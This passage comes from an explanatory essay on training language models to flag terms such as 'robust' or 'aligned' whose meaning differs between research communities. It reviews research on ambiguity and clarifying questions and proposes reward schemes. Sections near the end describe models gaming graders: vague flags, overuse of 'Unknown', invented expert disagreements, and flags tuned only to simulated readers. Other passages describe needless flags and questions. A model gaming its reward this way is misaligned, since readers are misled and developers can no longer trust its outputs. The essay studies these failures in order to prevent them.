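| Prompting, 4B model | 45.5 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| Prompting, 235B model | 45.5 | 42.1 | 18.3 | 57.8 | 38.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 4B | 20.3 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 74.7 | 9.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4B | 61.0 | 40.7 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 49.1 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best coverage on all three collections, even against a model almost 60 times as large. The AmbiQT column matters most for safety terms, because a useful model must handle words it never saw in training. Supervised fine-tuning did well on Ambrosia but no better than the untrained model on AmbiQT. (The two collections share some types of ambiguity, so this was a fairly gentle test of transfer.)

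The result is much less encouraging for clear questions in Abg-CoQA, where the reward was supposed to improve precision but precision stayed at about 41%. The model included the correct answer 91% of the time but often added unnecessary alternatives. One possible reason is that three-quarters of its training examples were ambiguous, and extra answers carried no penalty on those. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving too many interpretations is better than silently guessing wrong. That may be right for a single request, but the argument is less convincing for a long report, where readers tire of notes.

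Three annotators checked the model's interpretations of 30 ambiguous examples from the test set of each training collection, Abg-CoQA and Ambrosia. They judged that the stated interpretation supported its answer in 90.0% of cases for Abg-CoQA and 91.7% for Ambrosia. The model had learned to produce these interpretations without seeing any examples of correct ones.

### Learning when to ask

A list of interpretations isn't always welcome. Someone driving can't easily listen to four of them, and someone in a hurry may prefer a guess. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to choose between a direct answer, a list and a clarifying question, depending on how much each would bother the user.

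In self-play, two models talk to each other. One plays the user and knows what the question means. For example, it may know that a question about Louisville's national basketball championships refers to the women's team. The other plays the assistant and sees only the question and two prices, α for each clarifying question and β for each word of the final answer. The reward is

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words),

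with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a clarifying question would raise expected accuracy by 12 points. Asking is worthwhile if α is 2 but not if it is 20. A list that adds 15 words for the same 12 points is worthwhile if β is 0.7, because the words cost 10.5, but not if β is 5.

For each question, Berant and colleagues sampled many conversations and found which course of action had the highest average reward across all the meanings the user might have had. They then fine-tuned the assistant on the best conversations that followed that course. Averaging matters because an assistant that guesses "women's team" can get a high reward by luck, and training on that conversation would teach it to guess.

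On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, the trained model, Gemma 2 9B, earned an average reward of 6.6. The untrained model earned 1.3 when required to answer directly every time, and −34.5 when given the penalties and allowed to choose whether to ask a question. The trained model asked questions in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, and in 18% when the penalty, α, was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted but not trained for the task, asked more often as the penalty increased.

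Flags add words to a response, so the results for β, the penalty on words, are more relevant here than those for the penalty on questions, but they are also weaker. Berant and colleagues looked at cases where a large increase in one of the penalties should have changed what the model did. When the penalty on questions rose, the model made the right change in 45% of such cases on AmbigQA and 62% on a collection of questions about financial documents. When the penalty on words rose, the figures were only 9% and 14%. They suspect that the untrained model wrote better clarifying questions than lists, and so gave the training more good examples of questions. The experiment is weak support for a setting that would give a hospital more flags than a casual reader, though the idea is attractive.

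### Judging a reply by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that training on human preferences discourages clarifying questions, because a rater who sees one reply at a time tends to prefer a complete answer over a question whose benefit comes later.

The researchers address this by continuing the conversation before choosing the preferred reply. Several simulated users, each expecting a different answer, respond to the clarifying question, and the model then answers each of them. The preferred reply is the one that leads to the expected answer for the most users. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions. The researchers then train the model with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred replies more likely and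 rejected ones less likely than they were before this training.

The experiment tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. When the models always asked a question before answering, training on ordinary preferences gave F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5. Training on the simulated outcomes instead gave 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9.

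Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose whether to ask, with more modest results. The Llama 2 version agreed with people about which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for asking at random equally often. It was better at recognising when a direct answer would do (61.9% against 55.4%). The training seems to have taught it to recognise when asking would help it answer, which isn't quite the same as recognising what people find ambiguous.

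Something similar could work for rewrites. A simulated regulator would read two versions of a summary, use each to answer a question about what the researchers tested, and prefer the version that led to the right answer. If both or neither did, it would prefer the version without a flag.

### Differences between models and between readers

A model can explain only the meanings it has learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ambiguity in a question from the ambiguity that a particular model can act on. For example, Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book*, and Scarlett Johansson voiced it in the 2016 film. If a user asks who voiced the snake, a model that has learned about both films should clarify which one the user means, but a model that has learned only about the 2016 film can't offer the 1967 answer.

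To estimate what a model knows, Tang and colleagues ask it several times to list all plausible answers to a question. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that it should have only that answer, for example by specifying the 1967 film. The model then answers the rewritten question in several fresh attempts. If it reliably gives the original answer, that answer stays on the list.

The method helped weaker models most. On AmbigQA, Qwen3-30B had an F1 score of 46.3 with the method and 24.5 when it listed the answers once. GPT-5.5 scored 49.3 with the method and 46.9 with the single list, but did slightly better with the list on ambiguous database requests. The check can't catch an error that the model makes consistently.

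Developers should test whether a model knows how each research community uses a safety term before training it to flag differences in meaning. If it doesn't know that statisticians use "bias" to mean average error, for example, rewarding it for naming the statisticians' sense may teach it to make senses up. When the model doesn't know a sense, its training examples should either include the relevant entry from a sense inventory or leave the term out.

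Whether a passage needs a flag also depends on the reader. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) studies descriptions such as "original", which can refer to an essay's ideas, style or structure. It points out that what is ambiguous to one user may be perfectly clear to another, and that no outside fact settles what a subjective description means. Each "needs a flag" label therefore has to apply to a passage and a named reader together.

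### Training data for safety terms

The most useful training examples come in pairs that differ in one respect. In some pairs, the passage stays the same and the reader changes. If a paper calls a classifier robust to pixel attacks, the model should explain "robust" to a regulator but not to a researcher who studies attacks. In other pairs, the term and the reader stay the same and the passage changes. The model should explain "risk" to a safety engineer when it means average loss, but not when it means the likelihood and severity of injury. A model that flags words from a memorised list will treat both examples in a pair the same way and get one of them wrong.

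Experts from both communities should supply the labels, as they would for a test. Going by Saparina and Lapata's collections, about 1,000 divergent passages might be enough for a first attempt, though stronger models and harder texts could change that. If three experts from each community label those and 1,000 coinciding passages, the project needs 12,000 labels, which would take 400 hours of expert time at two minutes each.

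The preferred rewrite either states the claim in plain words or names the senses and who uses them. For example:

> The paper calls the classifier "robust" because it resists tiny, deliberate changes to pictures. Regulators often use the word for dependable performance in unexpected conditions, which the researchers didn't test.

The rejected rewrites should include some that leave the term unexplained, some that give the source's term the meaning regulators use, and some that add "experts disagree about robustness" when they don't. When both communities mean the same thing by a term, the preferred rewrite should have no flag, and the rejected one should have a plausible but unnecessary flag. Without such examples, the model could learn that the longer rewrite is always better.

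Each training run should leave out at least one term for testing. A team could train on "robustness", "risk", "bias" and "safety", test on "alignment", and then repeat the process with a different term held out each time. If the model flags only the terms it trained on, it has learned a glossary, which a developer could have put in the prompt for much less money.

### One example and its reward

Suppose an official deciding whether a warehouse robot may work near people reads this in a report: "After the update, the robot was better aligned, completing 94% of operators' requests as asked. The risk of injury to staff, measured by likelihood and severity, did not change."

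The experts label "aligned" as divergent. The developers use it to mean that the robot does what its operators ask, while the officials would assume it means that the robot's goals don't conflict with people's interests. "Risk" means the same to both groups.

A rewrite earns 3 points if it states the claim about alignment plainly enough that the official can't misread it. If it keeps the word "aligned" and adds a note, the note earns 1 point for the developers' sense, 1 for the sense the official would have assumed and 1 for saying who uses each. A needless note costs 1 point, as does a note that names no sense at all. A note that gives the developers' word the wrong sense costs 3. Silence earns nothing. (The main values keep the ratio of three to one from the flagging threshold.)

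| Attempt | What the rewrite does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes "The robot is better aligned, and the risk of injury is unchanged" | 0 |
| 2 | Adds a note: "The developers use 'aligned' to mean that the robot does what operators ask. Researchers who study AI takeover use it for systems whose goals don't conflict with people's, which this figure doesn't measure." | 3 |
| 3 | Adds the same note, and another saying that "risk" has several meanings | 3 − 1 = 2 |
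| 4 | Adds two notes, saying that "aligned" and "risk" each mean different things to different experts | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 5 | Writes "The robot did what operators asked 94% of the time, and the risk of injury is unchanged" | 3 |

The average is 6/5, or 1.2. An algorithm like Saparina and Lapata's compares each attempt with the others, so it makes attempts 2, 3 and 5 more likely and the other two less likely. It reinforces attempt 3 at first despite the needless note. Once most attempts score 3, the average rises above attempt 3's score of 2, and the algorithm makes the same rewrite less likely. Under the plain recall reward, attempts 2 and 3 would get the same score, so training would not teach the model to drop the extra note.

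Attempt 5 has no flag and doesn't need one. If the model earned points only for flags, it would learn to keep difficult words so that it could explain them.

Training can also fail to start if all the attempts resemble the first one, because they all score 0 and the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. This could well happen, since models often recognise an ambiguity without mentioning it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes the same problem with clarifying questions. Its main reward measures how informative each question is, so it provides no training signal when the model never asks one. The paper therefore adds a bonus of 0.30 for asking when a request is ambiguous, with no matching bonus for staying silent when the request is clear.

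Another remedy is to start training with supervised examples. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studies dialogues in which an assistant must work out which object a user means. After supervised training, one method had an average reward of 0.881, which reinforcement learning then raised to 0.940.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers already publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and these could include a rule about flagging differences in meaning. Anthropic, for example, published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write synthetic training data.

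*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from the constitution that asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where its help falls short. So if Claude can't establish what "robust" means in a source it is summarizing, it should say so. The constitution also asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and to use neutral terms instead of loaded ones. Neutral terms need care in a rewrite because they can change the author's claim. If an author calls a hiring program "biased" as an accusation, an assistant that writes "shows differences between groups" removes the accusation.

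OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the rules of an earlier version, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Assume an objective point of view". OpenAI wrote in its own summary that models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should clarify assumptions and uncertain details. The latest update listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, dated 18 August 2026, clarifies how models should treat false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes list no change to the rules on assumptions or objectivity.

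The rule about assumptions is only a guideline, and under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, October version), context alone can override a guideline. A user who asks for "one simple sentence" might override it without meaning to. The rule on objectivity is harder to override because doing so takes an explicit instruction. Neither rule determines what the assistant should do in the case of the robust classifier. The assistant may have made no assumption about the paper, and the regulator makes the misleading one.

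Neither company claims that its models always follow these documents. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as a public framework for model behaviour that is partly a target, and doesn't claim that models already meet it. A rule that models should flag differences in meaning would be a statement of intent until someone measured whether they followed it.

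### Flags on everything

A model rewarded for flagging terms may start to flag every term it can. The low precision on Abg-CoQA shows that penalizing flags on clear cases doesn't always prevent this. Extra questions can also be useless. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, one system was right 78.2% of the time, no better than a system that never asked questions (79.2%). Its questions reduced its reward from 0.584 to 0.486, and most of them were offers to do something else, such as adding an item to the shopping cart.

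The same study shows that a model can learn to ask questions only when they are needed. One system asked a question in every ambiguous dialogue and in none of the clear ones. Another, trained with reinforcement learning, followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate object remained in over 99% of its decisions. Safety terms offer no such simple count, so teams will need to tune the penalty for needless flags on passages that the model hasn't trained on. The penalty can be too high. In one training run of a third method, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 dialogues, even where it needed them. A team should therefore repeat the training several times and check for both needless and missing flags.

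### Invented disagreements

A model could also learn that it scores well when it says research communities disagree about a term, and start inventing disagreements. The recall reward encourages this because it doesn't penalize extra interpretations of an ambiguous request.

The reward can require evidence for each sense in a flag. The model would have to cite a passage in the source or an entry in the sense inventory, and the grader would give no points for a sense without a citation. Tang and colleagues' check could be a second filter, since it removed many wrong answers and fewer right ones, although the benefit shrank with larger models. It would be a poor substitute for the evidence requirement, because a model that is highly confident in a non-existent dispute will pass.

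Training also needs rejected examples in which the model correctly reports two definitions of "robust" but wrongly adds that engineers and regulators disagree about the classifier.

### Flags that satisfy only the grader

Saparina and Lapata's model sometimes gave "The question is ambiguous" as an interpretation and "Unknown" as the answer. Some training examples had "Unknown" as a correct answer, and the model learned to overuse it. A flag such as "'Alignment' can mean different things" would have the same fault, because it looks careful but doesn't tell the reader what the different meanings are.

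The scoring in the robot example already penalises notes that don't say which meaning a term has, but a model may find other wording that a grader accepts and a reader can't use. A better reward would measure how much a flag improves readers' understanding. Suppose 45% of officials correctly say what the robot's developers tested when the summary has no flag, 80% when it has a specific flag, and 47% when it has a vague one. The reward would then be 35 percentage points for the specific flag and 2 for the vague one.

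Asking real officials about every attempt would be too slow, so simulated readers would have to judge most of them. As in testing, though, a simulated reader may already know the technical sense and do well even when the flag wouldn't help an official. Zhang and colleagues used one simulated user for training and a different one for testing, so that a model couldn't succeed merely by suiting the first. A team could do the same and regularly compare the simulated readers with a few dozen real ones. If the simulated scores keep rising while the real ones don't, the model is learning to write flags that work only on the simulated readers, and the team should stop training and change the simulation.

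### Experts who disagree about the labels

Three officials may disagree about what they would have assumed. A majority vote would hide the disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues keep every annotator's answer and count how many people each reply satisfies. The same approach works for flags, because the share of officials who would be misled can replace the probability in the flagging threshold. At a ratio of three to one, the preferred rewrite includes a flag if one official in three would be misled, but not if only one in five would.

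If experts in the source community disagree about what "safety" means in a passage, the preferred rewrite should state that the meaning is ambiguous. Rewarding the majority's reading would train the model to sound certain about a meaning that experts dispute.

Some disagreements are mistakes. Berant and colleagues found implausible interpretations in AmbigQA and kept only the questions where Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the human labels. Tang and colleagues corrected 100 questions by hand. Filtering with a model takes less work, but for safety terms it would tend to discard the passages that the model misinterprets in the same way as the reader, which are the most useful ones for training it. When the model and the experts differ, the experts should reread the passage, and each expert should write a sentence explaining their choice.
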